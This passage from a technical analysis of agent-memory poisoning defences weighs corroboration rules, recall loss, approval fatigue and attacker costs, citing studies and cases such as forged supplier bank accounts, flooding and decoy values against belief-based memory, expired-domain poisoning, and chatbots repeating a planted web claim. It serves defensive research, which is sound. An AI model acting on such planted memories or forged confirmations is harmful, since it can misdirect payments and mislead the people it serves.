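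Some biased answers get past SAFE-Mem too. It treats factual questions as requests for a description, which any web page can supply, so a false exchange rate or drug dose could still reach the user. Li and colleagues treat such attacks, which assert a false fact without claiming any authority, as outside the system's scope.

*PerMIT* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the model that plans the agent's actions can't read untrusted memories. A second model, which has no tools, searches them and returns only a handle, a reference that the planner can use without seeing the text behind it. The planner can read the text once a person, a language model or both have confirmed it. An unconfirmed memory can't influence the plan, but work stops for confirmation whenever the planner needs to read one. A language model that sees only the memory would confirm it no more reliably than a content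 screen.

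## The cost in recall: true information with only one source

A corroboration requirement can't tell an honest note with one source from a forged note with one source, so it withholds both. The honest notes it withholds are its main cost. If the rule demands k independent trusted sources, its recall is

R(k) = (true, useful memories with at least k such sources known to the agent) / (all true, useful memories)

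Only sources the agent has read count towards corroboration. A supplier's new bank account may appear in a signed contract, in the bank's records and on the supplier's portal, but an agent that has read only the contract has one source.

### How recall falls as the threshold rises

Suppose a fact has three independent trusted sources, and the agent has a 0.3 chance of meeting each one, regardless of whether it meets the others. Then

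P(at least one) = 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

P(at least two) = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

The agent learns the fact 66% of the time but can act on it under a two-source rule only 22% of the time. Recall is therefore 22/66, or about 33%, which means the rule stops the agent from using the fact in two thirds of the cases where it has learned it. The table gives recall for other cases.

| Independent sources in the world | Chance of meeting each | Recall at k = 2 | Recall at k = 3 |
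|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 33% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 69% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 41% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 88% | 64% |

If a fact has n sources and the agent rarely encounters any of them, recall at k = 2 is roughly (n − 1)p / 2, where p is the chance of encountering each source. Halving how much the agent reads therefore roughly halves its already low recall.

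The rule also delays the memories it eventually lets through. If each of the three sources turns up at random, once every six months on average, the first arrives after about two months and the second about three months later. For those three months the agent has a true memory it can't act on.

Real agents don't encounter sources independently. An accounts agent probably sees many documents about its company's largest suppliers and very few about a plumber the company paid once. Average recall could therefore be respectable even if recall for information about the plumber is near zero.

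### Memories that rarely get a second source

Personal preferences often have only one possible source, the user. Most designs let the agent act on the user's own words without corroboration, so the corroboration requirement does harm only when the preference arrives through somebody else, as when an assistant emails that the director no longer takes meetings on Fridays.

Local facts can also have only one source. In the simulated working week that Torres and colleagues built for their attack tests, a facilities team sends an email moving a daily meeting to another room while the usual one gets new audio-visual equipment. Nobody else has any reason to announce the move.

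A recent change has only one source at first, and until others appear, the trusted records all give the old value. Corrections have the same problem for longer, because copies of the original error may keep circulating. A warning becomes less useful while the agent waits for a second source. If a supplier's mailbox has been sending strange messages, the first report of it will be uncorroborated, and the second may come from a customer who has already lost money.

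Some of these memories come from a source that decides the fact in question, so the agent needs to verify who sent the information rather than find a second source. The facilities team, for example, decides where the meeting takes place. An operator could let messages from the team's authenticated account change room bookings and nothing else, although anyone who took over that account could send people to the wrong room. A supplier likewise decides which bank account it uses, but an ordinary email doesn't prove that the supplier wrote it.

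### How common single-source facts are on the web

The best counts of single-source facts come from the web, not from agent memory. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, studied 1.6 billion distinct facts that 12 extraction programs had collected from over a billion web pages. Each fact was a triple, such as "Tom Cruise, date of birth, 3 July 1962". Of these triples, 51% came from a single page and 75% from a single extraction program.

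A rule requiring two pages would discard that 51%. Only about 30% of the single-page triples were accurate when checked against Freebase, a large public database of facts. But if that rate holds for the triples that couldn't be checked, the rule would discard roughly 240 million true facts out of about 800 million triples. The number of true facts may be higher, because Freebase was incomplete and the comparison could count a true triple as false.

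These figures don't measure the recall an agent would have under a two-source rule. Many of the errors came from the extraction programs misreading pages, and an agent that reads a few emails with a modern language model would misread less often. Some pages may also have copied others, so the share of triples with only one independent source was probably above 51%.

Instead of counting sources, an agent can trust a single source with a good record. This requires enough past claims to judge the source by, and most web pages don't supply them. In a later collection of 2.8 billion triples, described in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), 74% of web addresses contributed fewer than five triples each. Four correct claims are weak evidence of reliability, because a source that is right 95% of the time gets all four right with probability 0.81, and one that is right 70% of the time does so with probability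 0.24. A company has the same problem with its small suppliers, each of which may have written to it only a few times.

### What happens to true corrections in an agent's memory

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, measured the cost for an agent memory called Nous. Nous doesn't count sources against a threshold. It keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates the probabilities when a new statement arrives. Each statement has a reliability r, which is the lower of two scores:

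r = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

Firm wording therefore adds no weight to an email that arrives through a low-trust channel. The update takes r as the probability that a source states the true value, and divides the remaining 1 − r among the other values. If there are only two possible values, each statement multiplies the odds on the value it supports by r / (1 − r).

The odds are multiplied by 9 if r is 0.9 and by 0.43 if r is 0.3. Suppose the agent gives the supplier's new account a 10% chance of being right. An email from the supplier through a channel with a trust of 0.3 then lowers that chance to about 4.5%, and a second email lowers it further. So when there are only two possible values, an honest supplier's email makes the agent less likely to believe the correct account. The effect weakens with more possible values, and with four, the same email raises the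 odds slightly.

Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3. The cap on trust reduced average accuracy from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% where there was little conflicting evidence and 21% where there was a lot, so the average isn't a useful prediction for any particular agent. The 21% is more relevant to a supplier whose old account number appears in years of invoices.

The effect also appeared in a small coding assistant. When a legitimate correction arrived through a low-trust channel, the assistant with Nous gave the wrong answer and one with an ordinary memory gave the right one. Both tests used synthetic material, and Singh assigned the trust levels by hand. Like Karunanidhi's ranking test, in which accuracy fell to 0.042, they show that the loss can be large. They don't measure how often true corrections arrive through low-trust channels.

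### Why TMA-NM's perfect utility leaves this cost out

The 100% of legitimate actions that TMA-NM allowed in Louck's main benchmark covers only actions that already had enough support. Over all legitimate actions that rely on outside information,

share allowed automatically = share with enough support × share of supported actions allowed

TMA-NM allowed 100% of the legitimate actions that had two trusted sources, but the benchmark's design determined what share had them. If only a third of a company's legitimate actions have two trusted sources, TMA-NM will allow only a third without asking.

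Removing the corroboration rule cut completed tasks from 96% to 77%, so about a fifth of the tasks that TMA-NM completed needed the rule. That fraction depends on how many such tasks Louck wrote into the benchmark, and an office whose suppliers have no second channel would gain much less from the rule.

Louck also varied the threshold, k, on three models, giving each legitimate action between one and four supporters. The gate automatically allowed only actions with at least k supporters, as its rule requires. The table below applies this result to the earlier example of a fact with three sources.

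| Supporters known to the agent | Share of occasions in the example | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Allowed | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| 2 | 29% | Allowed | Allowed | Asks the user |
| 3 | 4% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Total allowed automatically** | | 100% | 33% | 4% |

None of the 18 attacks in this test succeeded at any threshold, including k = 1, because the attacker never controlled a trusted source. The test therefore measures the recall lost at a higher threshold but not any added protection. The example also favours the rule because it assumes that the first source is trusted, and a supplier's email is not a trusted source.

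### Two tests that found little or no cost

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measures the downsides of memory defences when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik ran each defence three times on five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about past dialogues. One defence was a provenance check that blocked anything not written by the user.

The check processed 2,250 turns of conversation and blocked none, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. The check had no measurable effect on accuracy, but as Bhowmik acknowledges, this doesn't show how much true outside information it would block. Such measurements are also noisy, since accuracy on one conversation differed by 9 points from the undefended agent's even though the check had blocked nothing.

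In another defence in the study, a language model judged each retrieved memory separately before each answer and dropped any it distrusted. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. Overall accuracy changed by only +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8.

An independent reviewer then examined 50 of the dropped memories, and Bhowmik decided the four cases the reviewer was unsure about. In 48 of the 50, nothing in the memory's content justified dropping it. Of those 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but only 3 coincided with a change from a right answer to a wrong one. So a defence can withhold a lot of true information with little effect on benchmark accuracy. A single-source memory is less likely to have another memory that can replace it, so a test of corroboration needs to count the true memories withheld as well as the wrong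 answers.

Torres and colleagues' defence also appears to make answers only slightly less accurate. At its strictest setting, a language model scores each candidate memory on seven points, including how far to trust the source, and ordinary code turns the scores into a decision. They tested it on a simulated week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which changed earlier plans. With A-Mem, one of the five memory systems, the stricter settings reduced F1 (a measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones) by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The small Llama model did worse because it blocked many legitimate memories.

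This defence didn't require a second source, which probably explains much of why recall fell so little. A harmless notice could enter memory on one person's word. The five events printed in the paper, including a team lunch, a moved product demonstration and the change of meeting room, all came from inside the company. A true notice of a new bank account would have been more likely to be rejected, because the strictest setting rejects any memory with a low safety score, and the defence gives its lowest score to memories that could change the agent's behaviour.

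### Asking the user

When a memory lacks support, most designs ask the user to confirm the action, which replaces a refusal with a delay and a little work. Confirmation works very well for preferences, because the user knows the answer. It works less well for a supplier's account number, because an employee who has seen only the email knows no more than the agent does. She has to check another source to add evidence, so the request should tell her where the account number came from and give the supplier's phone number already on file.

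The number of requests depends on recall. If an agent takes N actions a day on outside information, it makes about

N × (1 − R(k))

requests. With 30 actions a day and the three-source example, that is about 20 requests at k = 2 and 29 at k = 3. If one request in a thousand is forged, a user who gets 20 a day will see a forged one about every fifty days and honest ones the rest of the time.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve such requests without checking them. Suppose a user checks a fraction a of requests, catches every forgery among those, and approves the rest unchecked. A forged action that reaches her then succeeds with probability 1 − a, however sound the gate is. This probability is 10% if she checks nine requests in ten and 90% if she checks one in ten. A higher threshold can therefore make the agent less safe if the additional requests lead her to check a smaller fraction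 of the total.

A user who approves by habit gives the attacker much the same result as a compromised approval channel. Louck's zero attack success rates don't include this risk. His threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't control that channel, and no human users took part in the benchmark.

How much each approval covers also affects the burden. Under TMA-NM an approval covers a single action, so if the agent still relies on the supplier's email next month, the next invoice will need a new approval unless two trusted sources have confirmed the account by then. Under Xu and colleagues' firewall, one confirmation could cover a year of payments to the same account. This means far fewer requests, but one careless approval could send a year's payments to a fraudster.

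### Using the memory without acting on it

Under an action gate, the agent can still use a single-source memory to answer questions, so it loses no recall when answering them. Because false memories can then mislead the user, the agent should give the source along with the claim.

Warnings justify a further exception, in which a single untrusted source could pause an action but not start one. If an email says that a supplier's old account is no longer secure, the agent could hold the next payment and tell an employee why. Acting on a false warning would usually just delay the payment, whereas ignoring a true one might lose all the money. An attacker could abuse this by sending enough false warnings to stop all payments, so each pause should end once a person has reviewed it.

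### Looking for a second source

The agent can search for a second source instead of waiting for one to turn up. In the three-source example, an agent that has already seen one source and has a 50% chance of finding each of the other two will find at least one of them 75% of the time. This raises recall at k = 2 from 33% to at least about 75%.

Searching works less well for obscure facts. In *Knowledge Verification for Long-Tail Verticals*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2017) tried to confirm facts about cheeses, tomatoes, gym exercises and yoga poses. They mixed about 19,000 true facts from specialist sources with many more false ones, then looked for support in existing databases, on the web and in records of search engine queries.

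The researchers found some supporting evidence for 60% of the true facts, but also for some of the false ones. After weighing the evidence, their system accepted 50% of the true facts, and 84% of everything it accepted was true. A simpler method based on web searches accepted 19% of the true facts, and only 22% of what it accepted was true.

Even with a search company's resources, 40% of these true facts had no visible support. The share without an independent second source was probably larger, because the evidence didn't have to be independent of the sites from which the facts came. These are also public facts that enthusiasts write about. A web search would be much less likely to support a supplier's account number or a change of meeting room. For such facts, the useful second source is a party the company already knows, such as the supplier's finance office, so the operator should list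 those parties in advance instead of letting the agent choose from search results.

### Matching the threshold to the harm

A company can set different thresholds for different actions. Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions and a higher threshold for large payments, password or permission changes, and bulk data transfers. For the most serious actions, Louck recommends fresh approval from the user.

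A simple calculation shows when a given number of sources is enough. Acting without asking is worthwhile if

odds that the memory is true > loss if it is false / benefit if it is true

The benefit here is what the company saves by not stopping to ask. The odds in this table come from the earlier calculation of how much agreeing sources add, starting from even odds. An attacker has a 2% chance of gaining control of all the sources at once in one column of odds, and of each source separately in the other.

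| Sources required | Odds if one attacker may control all | Odds if the attacker must take over each separately | Recall in the three-source example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 100% |
| 2 | 27 | 58 | 33% |
| 3 | 35 | 444 | 4% |

If a false note about a meeting room wastes ten minutes and a true one saves ten, the ratio of loss to benefit is 1, and one source is enough. An order for supplies that would lose £400 if the note were false and save £20 of staff time if it were true has a ratio of 20, so two sources are enough. A £10,000 payment that saves £50 of staff time has a ratio of 200. Three sources are enough for that payment if an attacker must take over each one separately. If one attacker may control them all, the odds that the note is true can't exceed 50 to 1 however many sources agree, so the agent should ask someone to check by another route.

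Requiring a third source reduces recall from 33% to 4% in this example. If one party might control all the sources, it raises the odds only from 27 to 35. A higher threshold is therefore worth the lost recall only if the operator has good reason to think that different parties control the sources.

The lowest tier has more effect on how often the agent has to ask for confirmation each day. Louck's lowest tier requires two sources, so the agent would have to ask before updating a calendar from the facilities team's email. Allowing one source for minor, reversible actions would remove many of these requests, but someone has to classify the actions correctly. Mislabelled actions let attacks through in Xu and colleagues' tests, and an action that looks trivial can have serious effects later. For example, editing a contact's phone number looks minor and reversible, but an employee might later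 use that number to confirm a new bank account.

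## Attacker cost: what the requirement makes more expensive

Each extra source a company requires lowers recall, so the requirement should at least make attacks harder. Attacker cost is the minimum money, effort or compromised systems an attacker needs to get an agent to act on a false memory. It depends on the easiest route, and a corroboration requirement makes only one route harder.

### The cheapest of three routes

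Louck argues from the formal model of TMA-NM that a successful attack needs one of three things: a forged origin label, control of at least two independent trusted parties, or control of the channel through which the user approves actions. In practice, an attacker doesn't have to break into the approval channel if he can deceive an employee into approving the payment. For a rule that requires k sources, attacker cost is therefore

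C(k) = min { S(k), L, A }

Here S(k) is the cost of producing k sources that pass as independent, L is the cost of getting one false memory stored under a trusted label, and A is the cost of getting one approval by deceit.

S(k) covers different work depending on what the rule counts. If it counts websites, the attacker has to build websites. Under TMA-NM, the attacker has to take over trusted parties, such as a company register and a bank's confirmation service. A single false label is enough to get past TMA-NM's two-source rule, but under Xu and colleagues' firewall the attacker would also have to forge a confirmation.

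The figures in this table are invented. They assume that each forged source costs $400.

| Sources required (k) | Forging the sources | Deceiving a user | Getting a false label | Attacker cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $400 |
| 2 | $800 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $800 |
| 3 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | $1,600 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |

Requiring a second source doubles the attacker's cost, and requiring a third adds $200. Requiring a fourth adds nothing, because deceiving a user is then cheaper than meeting the requirement.

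Because of approval fatigue, a higher threshold can even reduce attacker cost. Suppose a deceptive request costs $100 to prepare and the user checks nine requests in ten. One forged request in ten succeeds, so each success costs $1,000 on average, as in the table. If the threshold of three brings so many requests that she checks only half of them, each success costs $200. The attacker would then pay half of what he paid when the rule required one source. (This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert the company.)

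Forging sources may not take more work as k rises either. If one vendor runs two of the services that the rule counts, an attacker who takes over the vendor controls both with a single compromise. The same common control kept the odds from agreeing sources below 1/q.

### Cost per attack and cost per target

An attacker can often use the same forged sources against many agents. Suppose agents accept a claim if ten websites support it, and each convincing forged site costs $50. The ten sites cost $500 in total, which is only 50 cents per target if a thousand agents read them.

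The difference determines which attacks are profitable. If 1% of targeted agents pay the attacker, he needs an average payment above $50,000 to profit from attacking one agent, but only above $50 if he attacks a thousand.

In general, if F is what the attacker spends once, N is the number of targets and v is what he spends on each one, then

cost per target = F / N + v

Forging public websites adds only to F, so requiring corroboration from more websites has little effect on an attacker with many targets. Raising v requires evidence that the attacker must falsify separately for each company, such as an entry in the company's own ledger. A supplier's phone line falls between these two cases. Taking it over would probably cost more than building a website, but one takeover could mislead all of that supplier's customers.

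### When volume stops working

Singh simulated an attacker who used only repetition. Four trusted statements first established a true value, and the attacker then sent between 1 and 50 statements of a false one through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won, with 400 trials in each cell.

| How the memory decides | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
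| Newest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight depends on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Channel trust caps the weight (Nous) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To defeat majority counting, an attacker has to send more messages than the honest sources did, which takes almost no effort. If statements are weighted by their wording instead, the attacker doesn't need to outnumber the honest sources. The component that rated wording gave confidently phrased false statements an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

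Nous caps a statement's reliability at the trust of its channel, which is 0.2 for the attacker's channel here. If there are two possible values, each false statement multiplies the odds on the false value by at most 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so repetition makes the false value less likely. When Singh gave the attacker's channel the same trust as the others, the false value won every time, so the protection came from the trust levels and not from the arithmetic.

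The protection holds only up to a channel trust of 0.5, where each false statement multiplies the odds by 1 and has no effect. Above 0.5, each one shifts the odds slightly towards the false value. If the four trusted statements each have a reliability of 0.9, the odds are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of the true value. Overturning them takes 44 false statements at a channel trust of 0.55, and 22 at 0.6. This fits Singh's result that the defence held against any volume of false statements at a channel trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

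The limit is lower when there are more possible values. With n values and a reliability of r, each false statement multiplies the odds of its value relative to the true one by r(n − 1) / (1 − r). At a reliability of 0.2, this factor exceeds 1 once there are six values. Nous adds any new value it receives to its list, so an attacker could mention four decoy account numbers and then repeat the one he wants about 40 times. Singh's flood repeated a single false value, so it didn't test this attack.

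Attackers can use less effort by sending false statements through a more trusted channel. When Singh sent the same false statements through a trusted tool, the statements took on the tool's trust level and attack success returned to 100%. Success fell back to 0% when the tool's output had the trust level of its original source. Singh simulated this correction but did not build the software that would trace the source.

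Under a cap on channel trust, the attacker needs access to a more trusted channel, because sending more messages through a less trusted one doesn't help. That access may still be easy to get. If the trusted tool is an invoice reader that processes any attachment, one email is enough.

### Access for the price of a login

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) compares two kinds of access. SMSR uses a key kept on the server to sign every memory that the agent writes in normal use, and it ignores unsigned memories at retrieval. Sharma planted false company policies, such as a wrong spending limit, in the memory of a simulated office agent and tested 15 scenarios.

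Without a defence, attackers who could write directly to the database succeeded in 93–100% of scenarios. With signatures, they never succeeded, whether they planted one entry or three. But logged-in users who planted the entry by talking to the agent still succeeded in 93–100% of scenarios, because the agent signed it. Signing therefore removes the benefit of breaking into the database, but attackers can still use an ordinary account, which is easier to get.

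SMSR's second component makes the attacker plant more entries. It retrieves up to 20 relevant memories, answers the question five times, each time using a random sample of five memories, and takes the majority answer. These results are for a logged-in attacker, with 450 trials in each tested case. The worst-case limit is the highest attack success rate possible under Sharma's proof with a pool of 20 memories.

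| Planted entries | Attack success, 10 genuine memories | Attack success, 20 genuine memories | Worst-case limit, pool of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | Not tested | 40% |
| 3 | 93% | Not tested | 68% |

A larger store of genuine memories helps, but an attacker who can plant one entry can usually plant three. The component also needs a judge that can recognise a malicious answer. Sharma's scenarios specified the correct and malicious answers in advance, but an agent with only one note about a supplier's account has nothing to compare that note with.

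Retrying also takes an attacker little effort. *MAFIA* (2026) describes an attack on shared agents that screen incoming queries, and it limits the attacker to a fixed number of queries for each false association he wants to plant. It explains that without this limit he could resubmit variants until one passed, so the screen would only delay him. He could also outnumber the genuine records. If a screen catches 95% of variants and each passes or fails independently, he needs 20 tries on average. A screen therefore hinders an attacker much more if the operator also limits retries or investigates failures.

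None of these experiments measures attacker cost in money or working time. Singh varies the number of false statements, Sharma varies the number of planted entries, and *MAFIA* limits queries, but all three report their results as success rates. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the write access their attack needs through a compromised plugin, a shared store or an insider, but they don't estimate the cost.

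The claim that provenance and corroboration raise attacker cost is mostly inferred from lower success rates. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, a success costs c / s on average. Cutting the success rate from 60% to 6% therefore makes each success ten times as expensive, but the total is still very small if an attempt only involves sending an email. The inference is stronger when a defence forces the attacker to obtain something they didn't need before, such as control of a trusted party.

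### What fake accounts cost

Market prices can fill part of this gap. Most online platforms send a code by text message to confirm that a new account belongs to someone with a phone, and vendors sell the use of a number for receiving it. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

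| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Ten British verifications would cost about a dollar. But when the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If the buyer also pays for failures, a 21% success rate at 26 cents per attempt would bring the price of a working account to about $1.24.

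These prices are a reasonable guide to the cost of defeating a rule that counts reviewers, forum members or social media accounts. They may also indicate what Sharma's logged-in attack would cost against a shared agent that admits anyone with a phone number. They don't include the work of giving an account a believable history, and they don't indicate the cost of impersonating a bank or a company register.

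Price differences between countries suggest that stricter identity checks can raise an attacker's costs far more than requiring more accounts. Verifying an account with a Japanese phone number costs about fifty times as much as with a British one, which the Cambridge researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Requiring a second British account only doubles the attacker's cost. But stricter checks help only if the attacker can't use numbers from a cheaper country. On Facebook, for example, an account registered in one country can post about another without most users noticing.

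### What an old website's reputation costs

An attacker can also buy a source that already has a good reputation. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied image training datasets distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. Users of these datasets download the images from the listed sites. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

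At July 2023 prices, an attacker could spend less than $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 of about 400 million. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains and recorded at least ten downloads of the dataset a month. At that rate, an attacker would have paid at most about 50 cents for each download he could poison.

An attacker pays this price for a wrongly trusted label when a company has listed a website as trusted and the domain later expires, because the new owner inherits the label. Encryption certificates don't reveal the change of owner, because the buyer can get new ones, as Carlini and colleagues did for every domain they bought. Louck recommends tying labels to an authenticated identity and raising an alert when a source's identity no longer matches its label. This could catch the change if the identity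 depends on a key that the buyer doesn't have.

The $60 figure doesn't measure the cost of taking over a particular source, because Carlini and colleagues looked for the cheapest domains per image, while a fraudster needs one that a particular agent trusts. A supplier that is still in business will probably keep renewing its domain. They searched two of the collections for signs of the attack and found none. Six of the ten collections have since added checks that detect changed images, so the same money may now buy less.

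An attacker needs only time to plant false text in some reputable sources. Wikipedia's editors usually undo malicious changes within minutes, but the site publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied, so that the copy keeps the false text after editors correct the live page. An agent's memory can have the same problem, since a saved note about a web page doesn't change when somebody corrects the page.

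### One page and twenty minutes

Sometimes the attacker needs only one source. Early in 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a made-up contest. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the claim within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

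The case shows roughly how much effort it takes to plant a false claim when a system accepts one source and nothing contradicts it. The same page changed the answers of two companies' chatbots for anyone who asked, so the effort per target can be low. Requiring two websites would have added little work unless the chatbots could detect that Germain had written both.

The page about hot-dog-eating journalists is weaker evidence about an agent that pays suppliers. It had no competition because hardly anyone had written about the subject, whereas a forged account number has to compete with the one on file. The chatbots also appear to have found the page through web search rather than stored memory, and they only answered questions rather than taking actions. The effect didn't last either, as Gizmodo later found that Google no longer named Germain and that ChatGPT described the claim as false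 when pressed. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reported that Google has since updated its spam policies to mention the manipulation of AI answers, although Google says this only clarifies rules it already enforced.

A stranger can buy or make all the accounts, domains and web pages in these examples. If a corroboration requirement counts them, an attacker can meet even a high threshold for a few hundred dollars or a few days' work. We can't use these figures to estimate how hard it would be to take over a bank's confirmation service, or to deceive an employee who phones the supplier on a number already on file.

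### What the defender pays

The requirement adds work for the defender on every decision, including legitimate ones. The computing overhead can be tiny, as in TMA-NM, which adds only its microsecond check and one short calculation for each log entry.

SMSR's sampling takes far more computation, because the agent answers each question five times and a judge assesses every answer. The share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%, which is probably a difference of one answer, since Sharma ran 80 such trials across four configurations. Signing has a less obvious drawback. If the company replaces its signing key, for example after a leak, the agent can no longer use any memory signed with the old one.

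Nous can lose information when it writes to memory, because it has to turn each statement into a structured fact before it can weigh the evidence. On 30 real facts about a software project, it could answer 100% of questions with perfect extraction but 97% with the actual extractor. Singh regards this loss as a minimum, since a normal search would also miss facts that the extractor had filed in the wrong place.

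People's time is probably the largest expense. In the earlier example of 30 actions a day, requiring a third source added about nine confirmation requests. If each takes two minutes to check, the company spends an extra 18 minutes on them every day. An attacker who forges public websites at $50 each only has to pay for the third one once.

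## Coordinated forgery of sources

A corroboration requirement works worst when one party supplies all the sources. Enough sources agree to meet the threshold, but the agent has no more evidence than the first source gave it. An attacker can arrange this in three ways, each of which needs a different defence.

| Form of forgery | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Many untrusted items agree | Ten websites and three emails all give account X | Count only sources on a trusted list |
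| Trusted sources share a controller or an upstream source | Two registers buy their data from one provider, which the attacker has taken over | Record who runs and supplies each source |
| The attacker's text arrives through the user's own channel | A link fills in the user's message box | Label text by its author, not by the box it appears in |

TMA-NM handles the first form because untrusted items never count as support, however many of them agree. Louck also tested an attacker who knew the design and wrote forged confirmations such as "Bank-confirmed" into the planted text. Agents without a defence carried out the attack in 22% of runs, and agents with TMA-NM never did. With a language model judging each memory, attacks still succeeded in 13% of runs, so the judge stopped fewer than half of those that would otherwise have worked, compared with about 85% when the attacks were blatant.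 Forged confirmations evidently work much better against a defence that reads the text than against one that checks its origin.

### Why counting identities fails

The first form is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. Douceur (2002) worked out when such attacks are possible in *The Sybil Attack*. In his model, participants in a network know each other only through the messages they send, much as an agent knows the people who write websites and outside emails. A participant sees identities, such as names or addresses, and needs to know whether two of them belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority to consult, it can either test identities itself or accept those that other identities vouch for.

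A useful test of whether sources are separate parties requires each to do something that one party couldn't do twice at once, such as solve a hard puzzle. The attacker's resources then limit how many parties he can pass as. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an ordinary phone, an attacker with the computing power of 500 phones can pass as 500 parties. If the tests happen at different times, he can pass as any number, because he can reuse the same equipment for each puzzle.

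Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a participant accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. Once an attacker has q identities of his own, they can vouch for as many more as he likes. He can also exploit honest vouchers. If C honest participants test newcomers at different times, an attacker with no more resources than the weakest of them can get this many identities accepted:

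g = ⌊C / q⌋

An attacker can divide the honest participants into groups of at least q, the number of vouchers required to accept an identity, and show each group a different identity. Each group then truthfully vouches for the identity it tested. With 1,000 honest participants and a rule requiring ten vouchers, the attacker gets 100 identities.

Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, participants can rule out the attack only if they all have nearly equal resources, test every identity at the same time, and require more vouchers than there are faulty parties. Douceur proves the limits on testing and vouching, but the claim that no large system can meet the conditions is a judgement, and a safe one for the open web, where anyone can rent more computers.

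### What a trusted registry costs

An authority can prevent one party from posing as many by giving each party only one identity. The authority may be explicit, like a company that issues certificates, or implicit, like whoever allocates internet addresses when a system uses them to identify computers. Douceur warns that an unrelated change in how addresses are allocated can remove this implicit protection. An agent that counts web domains as separate parties has even less protection, because registrars will sell one customer as many domains as they want.

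Louck presents TMA-NM's monitor, the software that assigns labels and runs the action gate, as the central authority that Douceur's result requires. None of the suppliers a fraudster invents will be on the operator's trusted list, however many there are.

Somebody still has to check each party before adding it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate these attacks completely, but adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring each party gets only one identity. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be costly. The certifying authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

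The effort of enrolling sources determines which ones a company leaves out. If enrolling a supplier takes an hour and saves two minutes of checking per payment, the company recovers that hour after 30 payments. It would therefore enrol its largest suppliers and leave out a plumber it paid once. It would also leave out new suppliers, private customers and anyone reporting a problem anonymously. Their information could still reach the agent, but it would never count towards the threshold.

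A list of trusted names also doesn't prevent the second form of forgery, because two listed sources may share an owner or a data provider.

### TMA-NM's stress test

Louck tested the second form on three models by letting the attacker take over trusted principals, which then confirmed the malicious value. One version of the monitor simply counted principals, while the other also applied TMA-NM's domain check, counting principals from the same administrative domain as one.

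| Principals the attacker controls | Sources required (k) | Attack success, simple count | Attack success, domain check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two in separate domains | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two in separate domains | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The gate is either open or closed in each row. When it is open, the result depends on whether the model attempts the action, so a third of the attacks in the 67% row failed because the model didn't attempt it. The last row would no longer be zero if the attacker took over a third independent principal. The result in the first row holds only if an untrusted memory points to the value, because otherwise TMA-NM doesn't apply the two-source rule.

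The third row shows the value of knowing about links between sources. With the same two compromised principals, attack success was 67% when the monitor ignored their shared domain and 0% when it took the domain into account. But the monitor already had the domain in its records, and the test doesn't measure how often a real company's records would contain such a link.

Someone has to enter these links and keep them current. An operator could ask each source who owns it and where it gets its data, but the answers will change when a source is sold or switches providers. Louck suggests mapping the dependencies and having sources formally attest to them, but this has yet to be built. Attestation would help when an attacker takes over an upstream provider, since the sources that use the provider are honest and have no reason to hide that they depend on it. It would help less if one owner had set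 up both sources to deceive.

Even incomplete records lower q, the chance that one attacker controls every source. If they exposed four-fifths of such cases, q would fall from the 2% in the earlier calculation to 0.4%, and three agreeing sources would multiply the odds by about 146 instead of 35.

### Looking for coordination in metadata

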